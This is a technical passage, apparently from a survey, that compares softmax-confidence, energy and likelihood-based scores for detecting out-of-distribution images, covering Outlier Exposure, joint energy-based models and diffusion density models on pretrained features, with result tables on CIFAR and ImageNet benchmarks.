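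Fort and colleagues trained a small classifier on the ViT's features with ten labelled images of each outlier class, and the AUROC on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 rose to 0.995, so the two sets of classes are almost completely separable by appearance. An ordinary detector lacks information about which differences count, which labelled examples can provide.

Fort and colleagues also tried the task themselves. Across 3,780 images, they picked out those that belonged to the ten CIFAR-10 classes, using only the class names, and averaged an AUROC of 0.959. This figure isn't directly comparable with the ViT's 0.977. When a person answers only yes or no, their AUROC equals the average of their accuracies on the two groups. The ViT gives graded scores, so its AUROC also depends on how well it ranks images that fall on the same side of a threshold. If its scores followed normal distributions with equal spread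 in both groups, an AUROC of 0.977 would correspond to an average accuracy of about 92% at the best threshold, compared with about 96% for Fort and colleagues.

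## Both scores on the same outliers: Outlier Exposure and a joint energy model

Many comparisons of the MSP with likelihood combine figures from separate papers, so differences in test images or preprocessing may explain part of any gap in performance. Two studies allow a closer comparison. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tested a CIFAR-10 classifier and a PixelCNN++ on the same eight kinds of outlier. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, computed both scores from a single network.

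### Training against auxiliary outliers

Outlier Exposure continues the training of a finished model with an auxiliary set of images that serve as examples of outliers. The auxiliary set must not contain the test outliers. For CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, after removing every picture that also appears in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Their classifier, a wide residual network, trained for ten more passes to minimize

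E_in[ −log p(y | x) ] + λ · E_aux[ −(1/K) Σ_k log p(k | x′) ]

with λ = 0.5. The first term is the ordinary classification loss on CIFAR-10 images x with labels y. The second is lowest when an auxiliary image x′ gets the same probability, 1/K, for each of the K classes.

The second term changes what the MSP measures. If the network could minimize the loss separately for every image, its output would be

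p(k | x) = [ p_in(x) · P(k | x) + λ · p_aux(x) / K ] / [ p_in(x) + λ · p_aux(x) ]

where P(k | x) is the true class probability. The density p_in(x), which cancels in an ordinary classifier, now affects the MSP through its ratio to p_aux(x). Take an image with an obvious class. If it is ten times as dense under CIFAR-10 as under the auxiliary set, its ideal MSP is 0.96. If the densities are equal, the MSP is 0.70, and if the auxiliary density is ten times higher, it is 0.25. In theory, then, Outlier Exposure turns the MSP into a kind of likelihood ratio, with the auxiliary images as the reference.

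PixelCNN++ has no classes, so Hendrycks and colleagues used a loss on pairs of images:

max{ 0, N + nll(x_in) − nll(x_out) }

Here nll is the negative log-likelihood, x_out is an auxiliary image, and N is the number of pixels. The loss is zero when the auxiliary image's nll exceeds that of the CIFAR-10 image by at least one unit per pixel. In its general form, the method adds this term to the model's original loss. The PixelCNN++ trained for two more passes, by which time the loss had converged.

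### Eight shared outlier sets

In the next table, each arrow goes from the original model's result to the result with Outlier Exposure. As in the OpenOOD results, false alarms are the share of CIFAR-10 images flagged when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. In the two-valued noise, every pixel value is either the minimum or the maximum. The blobs are computer-generated shapes with sharp edges, and Places365, like LSUN, contains photographs of scenes.

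| Outliers | False alarms, MSP | False alarms, PixelCNN++ | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 14.4% → 0.7% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.947 → 0.996 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| Two-valued noise | 47.6% → 0.5% | 61.4% → 50.3% | 0.799 → 0.998 | 0.442 → 0.565 |
| Blobs | 16.2% → 0.6% | 17.2% → 1.3% | 0.945 → 0.998 | 0.932 → 0.995 |
| Textures | 42.8% → 12.2% | 96.8% → 48.9% | 0.884 → 0.977 | 0.694 → 0.888 |
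| SVHN | 28.8% → 4.8% | 98.8% → 86.9% | 0.918 → 0.984 | 0.158 → 0.758 |
| Places365 | 47.5% → 17.3% | 86.1% → 50.3% | 0.878 → 0.962 | 0.748 → 0.893 |
| LSUN | 38.7% → 12.1% | 76.9% → 43.2% | 0.891 → 0.976 | 0.764 → 0.909 |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.5% → 28.0% | 96.1% → 89.8% | 0.879 → 0.933 | 0.524 → 0.685 |
| Mean | 34.9% → 9.5% | 66.6% → 46.4% | 0.893 → 0.978 | 0.658 → 0.837 |

The MSP has the higher AUROC on every set except Gaussian noise, both before and after Outlier Exposure. But on two-valued noise, likelihood has an AUROC of 0.442 before Outlier Exposure, which is worse than guessing. This is possibly because PixelCNN++ gives the darkest and brightest values all the probability that its smooth curves place beyond the permitted range. Encoding a value that is always one of these two extremes may then take little more than one bit, less than the average for a value in a CIFAR-10 photograph.

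Which model improved more on SVHN and CIFAR-100 depends on the measure. PixelCNN++ gained far more AUROC than the classifier, 0.600 against 0.066 on SVHN and 0.161 against 0.054 on CIFAR-100, but it started much lower. The classifier's false-alarm rate fell further, by 24.0 percentage points on SVHN and 15.5 on CIFAR-100, against 11.9 and 6.3 for PixelCNN++. The classifier also closed more of the gap between its starting AUROC and a perfect score, 80% against 71% on SVHN and 45% against 34% on CIFAR-100.

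### Why the classifier ended higher

Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain the difference. Lack of capacity is an unlikely cause, since Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath's PixelCNN++ separated clothing from digits perfectly when trained on the test outliers themselves. The more likely cause is difficulty applying what the model learns from auxiliary photographs to other kinds of image.

On SVHN, the effect of smoothness on likelihood is probably the obstacle. The pair loss requires the model to assign a smooth auxiliary image a lower likelihood than even a busy CIFAR-10 photograph, although smoothness greatly raises likelihood. Training evidently lowered the likelihood enough for many house numbers, but not for the smoothest. With Outlier Exposure, the threshold that catches 95% of the house numbers still flags 86.9% of the CIFAR-10 images, so the likeliest 5% of the house numbers remain likelier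 than 86.9% of the photographs. Smoothness affects the classifier less because any effect shared by all classes largely cancels in the softmax.

Labels are the more likely reason for the classifier's advantage on CIFAR-100, as they were without auxiliary outliers. The classifier already has features for animals and vehicles, so it only has to learn to spread its probabilities across classes when those features are weak or oddly combined, whereas PixelCNN++ has to learn from the auxiliary images which objects are unfamiliar. Serrà and colleagues also suggest that labels may give classifier-based methods an advantage.

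The comparison does not isolate either cause, because the two models differ in architecture and the number of extra passes as well as in their losses. CIFAR-100 is also closer to both models' training data than the name "outlier" implies, because its photographs come from the same collection as the auxiliary images, which probably include other pictures of the same objects.

### What makes a useful auxiliary set

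The auxiliary images need not resemble the test outliers. Exposing an SVHN classifier to ordinary photographs raised its AUROC for detecting icons and emojis from 0.964 to 0.998. Variety matters more than resemblance, though adding classes eventually helps little. Exposing a CIFAR-10 classifier to 10 CIFAR-100 classes gave an average AUPR of 78.5%, which rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and by only another 0.2 points with 50. A random 50,000 images from the large collection worked nearly as well as the number Hendrycks and colleagues normally used.

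Artificial outliers helped less than real ones. When the group distorted training images with noise, the classifier quickly memorized the distortion and detected new outliers no better than before. The group also tested images from a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce pictures by trying to fool a second network. These images raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.881 to 0.896, and subsequent exposure to real outliers raised it to 0.972.

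Even training on a large and varied set of outliers can fail to help with unknown classes that are similar to the known ones. On CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure raised the AUROC only from 0.754 to 0.757, although the average over eight outlier sets rose from 0.731 to 0.879. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, the AUROC on 69 other kinds rose only from 0.615 to 0.631. The formula's ideal output is therefore a poor guide when the network cannot tell known classes from unknown ones.

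### One network, two scores

Grathwohl and colleagues removed the difference in architecture. Their joint energy-based model (JEM) is a classifier whose logits also define a density over images. Writing f_k(x) for the logit of class k, they set

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

where Z is an unknown constant that makes the probabilities sum to one over all images and classes. Summing over the classes gives the density of the image:

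p(x) = Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) / Z

log p(x) = LSE(x) − log Z

LSE(x), short for "log-sum-exp", is the logarithm of Σ_k exp(f_k(x)). Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and returns the ordinary softmax, so the MSP comes from the same logits:

log max p(y | x) = max f_k(x) − LSE(x)

Adding the last two lines shows that the maximum logit equals log MSP plus log p(x), apart from the constant. Two images with logits (5, 1, 0) and (1, −3, −4) both have an MSP of 0.976, but their LSE values are 5.02 and 1.02. Under JEM, this shift of 4 in every logit, which the softmax discards, gives the first image e⁴, or about 55, times the density of the second.

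To make p(x) fit the data, JEM maximizes log p(x) + log p(y | x). Maximizing the second term is ordinary classifier training. Following the gradient of the first term raises LSE on real images and lowers it on images drawn from the model, so training doesn't require knowing Z. To draw an image, the sampler starts from uniform noise or an earlier sample and takes many steps, each of which changes the pixels in the direction that raises LSE and adds a little random noise.

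The AUROCs in the next table are for models trained on CIFAR-10. The ordinary classifier is a wide residual network, and the blends mix CIFAR-10 images with each other. Every pixel in the constant set is zero, so that row depends on essentially one image.

| Outliers | JEM, log p(x) | JEM, MSP | JEM, gradient score | Ordinary classifier, MSP | Glow, log p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
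| CIFAR-100 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| CelebA | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Blends | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Constant | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Uniform noise | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

JEM's MSP beats its density on five of the six sets, though by only 0.04 on CelebA. Both scores come from the same weights, trained with the same labels, so labels alone cannot explain why the MSP does better here.

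The order changes on uniform noise, where the density separates noise from photographs perfectly but the MSP tends to be higher on noise. The sampler is a likely reason. It starts from uniform noise and climbs towards higher LSE, so training works only if noise has a lower density than photographs, but no part of the training controls how evenly the classes share the probability on noise. The ordinary classifier's MSP reached 0.97 on the same images, so the density training seems to have made the MSP worse at detecting noise.

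JEM's density also avoids the reversal on SVHN that Glow shows. Grathwohl and colleagues suggest that labels help JEM, but an earlier energy-based model without labels reached 0.63 on SVHN, close to JEM's 0.67, while a Glow trained with labels reached only 0.07. The type of model therefore seems to matter more than the labels. However, JEM's density still tends to be higher for plain images. Among the images JEM generated, those with the highest density within a class had white backgrounds, and those with low density had colourful ones. The 100 densest samples were all cars, so a single density threshold may also flag some known classes as outliers more often than others.

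### The gradient score and unstable training

Grathwohl and colleagues propose a third score, the steepness of the log-density:

s(x) = −‖ ∂ log p(x) / ∂x ‖

A low s marks an outlier. The reasoning is that an image can have high density and still lie outside the typical set if the density around it is low. In that case, log p(x) should change rapidly nearby. Z does not depend on x, so it drops out of the derivative. For JEM, this score matches or beats the density on every set and is slightly better than the MSP on the blends.

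The reasoning fails for the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, the standard example of a typical set. There, the gradient's length equals the distance from the origin, so it is zero at the origin and about 55 on the shell where samples fall. The gradient score would therefore rank the origin as the most in-distribution point, as plain density does. Its success with JEM is thus an empirical result about that model. With Glow, the same score reached 0.95 on SVHN but only 0.27 on the blends and 0.29 on CelebA.

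JEM is also difficult to train. The models regularly diverged, and Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart them from a saved copy, lower the learning rate or take more sampling steps. They traced this to occasional samples with a far lower LSE than the rest, whose gradients were orders of magnitude larger. Neither clipping the gradients nor ignoring such samples stabilized training without harming the model. Each sampling step takes about as much computation as a training step of an ordinary classifier, and JEM normally used 20.

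The sampler runs for few steps and adds less noise than theory requires, so the training only approximates maximum likelihood. Nobody can check the result by computing bits per dimension on test images, because Z is unknown. The density of a better-trained joint model might therefore detect more outliers, or fewer.

### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, applied the same formula to ordinary classifiers, without JEM's density training. The energy is

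E(x) = −T · log Σ_k exp(f_k(x) / T)

which is −LSE(x) at the temperature T = 1 that they recommend. High energy marks an outlier. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number had almost the same MSP, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

These are their results for a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10. FPR95 is again the share of outliers accepted. iSUN is another set of scene photographs.

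| Outliers | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 56.0% | 33.7% | 0.898 | 0.926 |
| Places365 | 59.5% | 40.1% | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| Textures | 59.3% | 52.8% | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| SVHN | 48.5% | 35.6% | 0.919 | 0.910 |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.8% | 8.3% | 0.957 | 0.984 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 52.2% | 27.6% | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Mean | 51.0% | 33.0% | 0.909 | 0.919 |

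The paper's headline result is an average fall of 18 percentage points in FPR95, but the corresponding gain in AUROC is only 0.010. On SVHN and Textures, the energy score has a lower FPR95 than the MSP but also a lower AUROC, so it performs better at that one threshold but worse over the full range of thresholds.

Much of the energy score's behaviour follows from its closeness to the maximum logit. The difference LSE(x) − max f_k(x) equals −log MSP, which is 0.01 at an MSP of 0.99 and at most 2.3 with ten classes. The two scores are therefore nearly the same for confident predictions. When two images have the same maximum logit, the one with the more ambiguous prediction has the higher LSE and so counts as more in-distribution. For example, logits of (5, 5, 0) give an LSE of 5.70, while (5, 0, 0) give 5.01.

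### Is the energy a density?

In the conference version of the paper, Liu and colleagues write log p(x) = −E(x)/T − log Z and conclude that the energy is "linearly aligned with the log likelihood function". The equation is correct for the density that the logits define, which exists because Z is finite on a bounded range of pixel values. But it does not relate that density to the distribution of the training images.

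Ordinary classification training cannot supply the connection, because its loss ignores shifts common to all logits. Choose any density q(x), however unlike CIFAR-10, and add the following amount to every logit of a trained classifier:

c(x) = log q(x) − LSE(x)

The class probabilities and the loss stay the same, but the new LSE is log q(x). The data therefore do not determine which density a sufficiently flexible network learns. It could reach the same training loss with any density, including one that is a thousand times higher on house numbers than on CIFAR-10 photographs.

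In a later revision of the paper, Liu and colleagues drop the equation and argue from the gradient of the loss instead. Training raises the correct class's logit, and the energy of a confidently classified image is close to the negative of that logit, so training should lower the energy of in-distribution images, and it tends to. For example, if an image's logits move from (0, 0, 0) to (4, −2, −2), the energy falls from −1.1 to −4.0, although the average logit stays at zero. But the argument doesn't establish how much energy outliers have. A true density that rises on the training images must fall elsewhere, since its total is fixed, whereas a classifier's logits can rise on outliers too. The revision's conclusion that energies are "provably aligned with the density of inputs" is therefore too strong.

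An experiment with temperature also suggests that the score depends on evidence for a class rather than on a density encoded in the average logit. At a very high T, the energy ranks images almost entirely by that average, while at T = 1 it mostly follows the top logit. Liu and colleagues found that FPR95 increased as they raised T from 1 to 1,000, so the average logit is a poorer detector than the energy at T = 1.

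Comparing the energy score with JEM supports the same conclusion. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) asked why an ordinary classifier's energy should do so much better than JEM's log p(x), when the formulas differ only by a constant. The energy score's AUROC is 0.91 against JEM's 0.67 on SVHN, 0.87 against 0.67 on CIFAR-100, and 0.78 against 0.75 on CelebA. If the energy worked because it approximates a density, training it as a density should have helped. The comparison is not conclusive, because the networks differ and JEM is a less accurate classifier. JEM plausibly does worse because density training makes LSE respond to backgrounds and other details that a classifier can ignore.

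*Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a master's thesis, likewise separates training a full energy-based model from computing the energy of a network trained only to classify. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) gives the energy score a theoretical basis in likelihood, while *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as a measure of confidence over all the outputs, a description that fits an ordinary classifier better.

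### Fixing the energy with auxiliary outliers

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned classifiers with a loss that does depend on the shared level of the logits. It uses the same kind of auxiliary images as Outlier Exposure:

E_in[ max(0, E(x) − m_in)² ] + E_aux[ max(0, m_out − E(x′))² ]

For CIFAR-10, the energy loss penalizes training images with an energy above m_in = −23 and auxiliary images with an energy below m_out = −5. The total loss is the classification loss plus 0.1 times the energy loss.

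Even then the energy does not become a log-density. The classification loss is indifferent to the shared level, so the ideal energy for each image depends only on the new loss:

E(x) = [ −23 · p_in(x) − 5 · p_aux(x) ] / [ p_in(x) + p_aux(x) ]

An image with the same density under both sets gets a score of −14, whether that density is high or low. The ideal score measures the ratio of the two densities, as the MSP does under Outlier Exposure.

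With the same auxiliary images and training settings, energy fine-tuning had an average AUROC of 0.989 over the six outlier sets and an FPR95 of 3.3%, compared with 0.983 and 8.5% for Outlier Exposure. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the AUROCs were 0.885 for energy fine-tuning and 0.852 for Outlier Exposure. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once, so the smaller differences may partly reflect chance.

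## ImageNet and pretrained features: likelihood outside pixel space

When Kirichenko and colleagues trained their flow on a classifier's features instead of pixels, it no longer assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, although the AUROC was only 0.73. Two studies from 2025 extend this approach to diffusion models. A pretrained encoder turns an image x into a feature vector z. The developer fits a density p(z) to the features of the training images, and the detector flags images with a low p(z).

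An encoder trained to recognize objects discards much of the colour and texture that dominates a pixel likelihood. Its output is also far smaller than the image. A common Vision Transformer (ViT) outputs 768 numbers for a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values. But two images with the same z still get the same score, as they do with the MSP. Le Lan and Dinh's objection also applies, because a different encoder gives different coordinates and can reverse the ranking. The choice of encoder is therefore an assumption about which differences between images matter.

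### Likelihood on ImageNet features

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, first repeated the familiar failure. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels rated SVHN likelier than CIFAR-10, but one trained on the features of a CIFAR-10 classifier put the two datasets in the right order. They then moved to ImageNet with this procedure:

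1. Run the training images through a frozen encoder and store the feature vectors.
2. Train a diffusion model on these vectors. The network is a plain residual one with 12 blocks, since a feature vector has no rows or columns of pixels.
3. For a test image, compute z and estimate log p(z) by the probability-flow calculation.

The path from z to the Gaussian obeys

dz/dt = f(z, t) − ½ g(t)² s(z, t)

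where f and g describe how the model mixes noise into the features, and s is the trained network's estimate of the gradient of the log-density at noise level t. Writing F for the whole right-hand side, the log-likelihood is

log p₀(z(0)) = log p₁(z(1)) + ∫₀¹ ∇·F(z(t), t) dt

The divergence ∇·F measures how fast neighbouring points move apart. If the flow stretches a small neighbourhood to twice its width in one direction, the density at the start was twice as high as at the end, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the log-likelihood. Computing the divergence exactly would take a separate derivative for each of the 768 features, so Ding and colleagues estimate it from random directions. Training took about 12 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and the model scores 1,500 feature vectors per second.

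They also trained a class-conditional version, which takes the class as an extra input. At test time, the class c is the top prediction of the encoder's own classifier, and the score is log p(z | c).

The in-distribution data were the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The far-OOD sets were OpenImage-O (varied photographs), Textures, and iNaturalist (plants and animals), and the near-OOD set was ImageNet-O. The table gives AUROCs with a ViT encoder trained on labelled images. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how much of z lies outside the main directions of the training features.

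| Score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.961 | 0.819 | 0.894 |
| Energy | 0.971 | 0.934 | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.949 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.975 | 0.942 | 0.995 | 0.928 | 0.960 |
| ViM | 0.976 | 0.953 | 0.994 | 0.926 | 0.962 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.935 | 0.930 | 0.947 | 0.889 | 0.925 |
| Likelihood | 0.960 | 0.943 | 0.991 | 0.914 | 0.952 |
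| Class-conditional likelihood | 0.974 | 0.954 | 0.995 | 0.932 | 0.964 |

Likelihood beats the MSP on all four sets and lowers the mean FPR95 from 41.7% to 22.8%. But the Mahalanobis distance, which fits only a Gaussian to each class, scores higher than the unconditional diffusion model, and the class-conditional model beats ViM by about 0.001. Most of the improvement over the MSP therefore seems to come from using the features rather than from the more flexible density model.

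Ding and colleagues also write that likelihood consistently beats the next-best label-free score by 4.11 points of AUROC and 14.79 points of FPR95, but those margins are for OpenImage-O alone. Averaged over the four sets, the margins are about 2.5 and 8.4 points.

### What the encoder contributes

The next table gives mean AUROCs over the same four outlier sets for nine encoders. The last three, MAE, DINO and DINOv2, learned from images without labels, so they have no softmax output. MAE learned to fill in hidden patches of an image, while DINO and DINOv2 learned to produce similar features for different views of the same image.

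| Encoder | Labels in training | MSP | Likelihood | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | yes | 0.894 | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| Swin | yes | 0.876 | 0.916 | 0.922 |
| DeiT | yes | 0.795 | 0.829 | 0.855 |
| ResNet-50d | yes | 0.780 | 0.832 | 0.897 |
| RepVGG | yes | 0.781 | 0.820 | 0.878 |
| BiT | yes | 0.773 | 0.817 | 0.852 |
| DINOv2 | no | – | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| DINO | no | – | 0.872 | 0.873 |
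| MAE | no | – | 0.638 | 0.666 |

Likelihood has a higher AUROC than the MSP with every encoder that has an MSP score. With DeiT, though, likelihood has a worse mean FPR95 than the MSP (79.4% against 66.4%). Nearest neighbours clearly beat likelihood on the three convolutional encoders (ResNet-50d, RepVGG and BiT). Ding and colleagues suggest that these encoders' longer feature vectors, with 2,048 or 2,560 numbers, need a larger density model.

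The choice of encoder matters much more than the choice of score. ViT and DeiT have the same architecture, but their likelihoods differ by 12 points. Ding and colleagues list ImageNet-21K as the pretraining data for both, but DeiT is best known for training on the 1,000-class ImageNet alone, so the two may have differed in their training images as well as their training method.

MAE and DINO allow a cleaner comparison because they share an architecture and a training set, and both are trained without labels. Likelihood scores 0.638 with MAE features and 0.872 with DINO features. On iNaturalist, MAE's score falls to 0.414, so the reversal seen in pixel models also occurs in feature space. This may be because an encoder trained to restore missing patches has to keep the low-level detail that makes likelihood unreliable in pixel models.

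Labels add very little to the density model itself. Conditioning on the class raised the mean AUROC by 0.4 to 1.3 points across the six supervised encoders. But the ViT encoder was trained with labels, so its "label-free" AUROC of 0.952 is label-free only in the scoring step. DINOv2 used no labels at any stage, and its 0.932 still exceeds the ViT's MSP result of 0.894. However, DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images, while DINO was trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million.

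As in the CIFAR tests, the pretraining images may also include the outliers' classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li, Lu and colleagues, compares the MSP of 54 networks on ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-21K images whose classes do not overlap with the 1,000 in-distribution ones. Li and colleagues found that AUROC jumped for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, although their accuracy on the 1,000 classes hardly changed. Ding and colleagues' ViT was also pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and the ImageNet-O images come from the same collection. The ViT's score of 0.914 on ImageNet-O may therefore partly measure recognition of classes the encoder was pretrained on.

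Ding and colleagues also tested likelihood on microscope images of tissue, treating tumour-free images as in-distribution and tumours as outliers. Likelihood scored 0.894 with Uni, an encoder pretrained on pathology images, and 0.613 with DINO, which was pretrained on ordinary photographs. Nearest neighbours scored 0.884 and 0.608, so the choice of encoder again mattered more than the choice of detector. The density model needs no class labels, but someone must still identify tumour-free images for training.

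### Density from a ResNet-18

Järve and colleagues used weaker encoders, the ResNet-18 classifiers that OpenOOD supplies for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet). They trained a variational diffusion model, which learns its own noise schedule, on the classifiers' 512 features. They do not report the plain MSP, and the closest score in their comparison is the MSP with temperature scaling.

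The endpoint score in the table is log p(z) without the volume term, that is, only the Gaussian log-density where the path ends.

| Benchmark pair | Softmax with temperature | Likelihood | Endpoint score | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.885 | 0.897 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.917 | 0.933 | 0.939 | 0.927 |
| CIFAR-10 vs MNIST | 0.931 | 0.921 | 0.919 | 0.943 |
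| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 0.790 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.770 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 0.798 | 0.814 | 0.781 | 0.842 |
| ImageNet-200 vs NINCO | 0.867 | 0.508 | 0.614 | 0.861 |
| ImageNet-200 vs iNaturalist | 0.934 | 0.622 | 0.660 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet-200 vs Textures | 0.892 | 0.714 | 0.811 | 0.953 |

On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, likelihood now beats the softmax score without a compressor, a background model or any outliers. On ImageNet-200 vs NINCO, a set of hand-checked images from other classes, likelihood is no better than guessing. Nearest neighbours reach 0.861 on the same vectors, so the features do not explain the failure.

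Järve and colleagues suspect that the density model was too small for 200 classes, and their comparison with simpler models is consistent with a poor fit. On the near-OOD sets for ImageNet-200, a Gaussian that treats every feature as independent averaged 0.709, against 0.522 for the diffusion likelihood. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion likelihood did better, with 0.873 against 0.692. With CIFAR-100, the test images received visibly lower likelihoods than the training images, which is a sign of overfitting. Any such gap makes new in-distribution images look like outliers.

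A third score from the same diffusion model held up better on ImageNet-200, averaging 0.809 on near-OOD sets and 0.857 on far-OOD sets. The method takes the classifier's five most probable classes and measures how well the diffusion model predicts heavy noise given each class. It then applies a softmax to the five negated errors and takes the largest value, which is a maximum softmax probability over five classes. Any error that all five share cancels, just as p(x) cancels in an ordinary classifier, so the most stable of the three diffusion scores does not measure the image's likelihood. Its six near-OOD and far-OOD averages were also all below those of the temperature-scaled classifier.

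Järve and colleagues base their theoretical case for density on Bishop's argument that low density is the best possible score if the outliers are uniform. They conjecture that some transformation of the features always makes the outliers uniform, which is plausible under weak conditions. But in coordinates where p_out is constant, the in-distribution density is the ratio p_in/p_out from the original coordinates, multiplied by a constant. Building the transformation would therefore require the same knowledge of the outliers as computing the ratio.

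### The objection to both families

Li and colleagues reject both likelihood and classifier scores because neither estimates the probability that an input came from another distribution. Their argument against classifiers begins with the features that known and unknown classes share. They trained a ResNet-18 on only the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 and used dogs as outliers. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

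A low MSP can also reflect ambiguity rather than novelty, and many ImageNet photographs are ambiguous because they contain objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues tested only such photographs against ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC of logit-based scores fell to about 0.6. Conversely, networks classified the striped images in Textures with such high confidence that these scores did about as well as chance. Across 14 networks and three outlier sets, the MSP's mean FPR95 was 66.5%. With the largest DINOv2 model, it was still 56.2% on ImageNet-OOD.

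To find out how much of the error a better score could remove, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on the features of in-distribution images and outliers. Even this "oracle" had an error of more than 5% for the largest DINOv2 model on ImageNet-OOD. A nonlinear classifier might reduce the error further, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling the remainder irreducible for every feature-based method. Any limit set by the features would also apply to Ding and colleagues' likelihood, which is a function of the same kind of features.

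Much of the avoidable error came from feature directions irrelevant to the outliers. For ImageNet-trained networks, Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 principal components and chose the number that worked best on the test outliers. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. The components that helped most with ImageNet-OOD worsened detection on Textures and iNaturalist, so a developer could not have chosen them without knowing the outliers.

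### When a worse fit detects more

In the experiment most relevant to Ding and colleagues' method, Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture to the features of a ResNet-50, with one Gaussian for each ImageNet class. The Gaussians shared one covariance matrix, estimated from the data. Li and colleagues then replaced that matrix step by step with the identity matrix, which treats every direction as equally variable. The likelihood of held-out ImageNet features fell at each step, and the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose.

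For example, suppose features within a class have a standard deviation of 10 in direction A and 0.1 in direction B. An outlier lies 20 from its nearest class mean along A, and an ordinary image lies 0.3 from its class mean along B. Measured in fitted standard deviations, these distances are 2 and 3, so the ordinary image looks more unusual. With the identity matrix, they are 20 and 0.3, so the outlier correctly looks more unusual. But an outlier displaced by 1 along B would be 10 standard deviations away under the fitted model and would go unnoticed with the identity matrix.

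Li and colleagues' own one-dimensional example is similar. In-distribution data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and outliers from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A density model with the correct mean of 0 gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the model's mean far to the left makes the fit much worse but raises the AUROC to 0.921, because the score then flags large values of x. If the outliers had a mean of −2 instead, the shifted model's AUROC would be 0.079. The example shows that a model with a worse fit can detect outliers better, but it gives no reason to prefer badly fitted models in general.

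Ding and colleagues trained diffusion models on DINOv2 features, choosing each model's depth, learning rate and training time at random. They found that models that fit held-out features better, as measured by fewer bits per dimension, also detected outliers better. They present this as evidence that the conflict between fit and detection that Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath found in pixel models does not occur in representation space.

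The two findings contradict each other as general statements, but the experiments differ in almost every way. Ding and colleagues compared better- and worse-trained diffusion models on features from a self-supervised transformer. Li and colleagues deliberately deformed a Gaussian mixture on features from a supervised convolutional network. Neither group ran the other's test. Järve and colleagues' results were mixed. The flexible model detected more than the Gaussian on CIFAR-10 and less on ImageNet-200, but they do not report which model fitted ImageNet-200 better. There is therefore some evidence for choosing a density model by its likelihood with DINOv2 features, but none that this works with other encoders.

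Li and colleagues' other generative test is easier to reconcile with feature-space likelihood. They used the Diffusion Transformer (DiT), an image generator trained on ImageNet, and scored each image by DiT's training loss as a stand-in for a bound on the likelihood. DiT did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. It often restored noisy texture images accurately, although it had never trained on such images. DiT works on a compressed code rather than directly on pixels, and a decoder rebuilds the whole image from that code. The code must therefore keep texture and colour, which a classifier's features can discard. Ding and colleagues' likelihood on ViT features reached 0.943 on Textures, so DiT's failure, like the MAE results, is evidence against likelihood on codes made for reconstruction.

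The two sides also agree more on principle than their papers' titles suggest. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, and an exact density model would treat almost any dog as more of an outlier than any cat. Someone who wants to detect other animals should therefore model only "dog" and "cat". Li and colleagues conclude that a density should cover a coarse description of the image that keeps the relevant differences and ideally nothing else. Ding and colleagues hope an encoder provides roughly that description. The two sides still disagree about whether one encoder can provide it for outliers nobody has specified, and results from four outlier sets and a ViT pretrained on a very large labelled collection are not enough to settle the question.

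### Diffusion models on pixels

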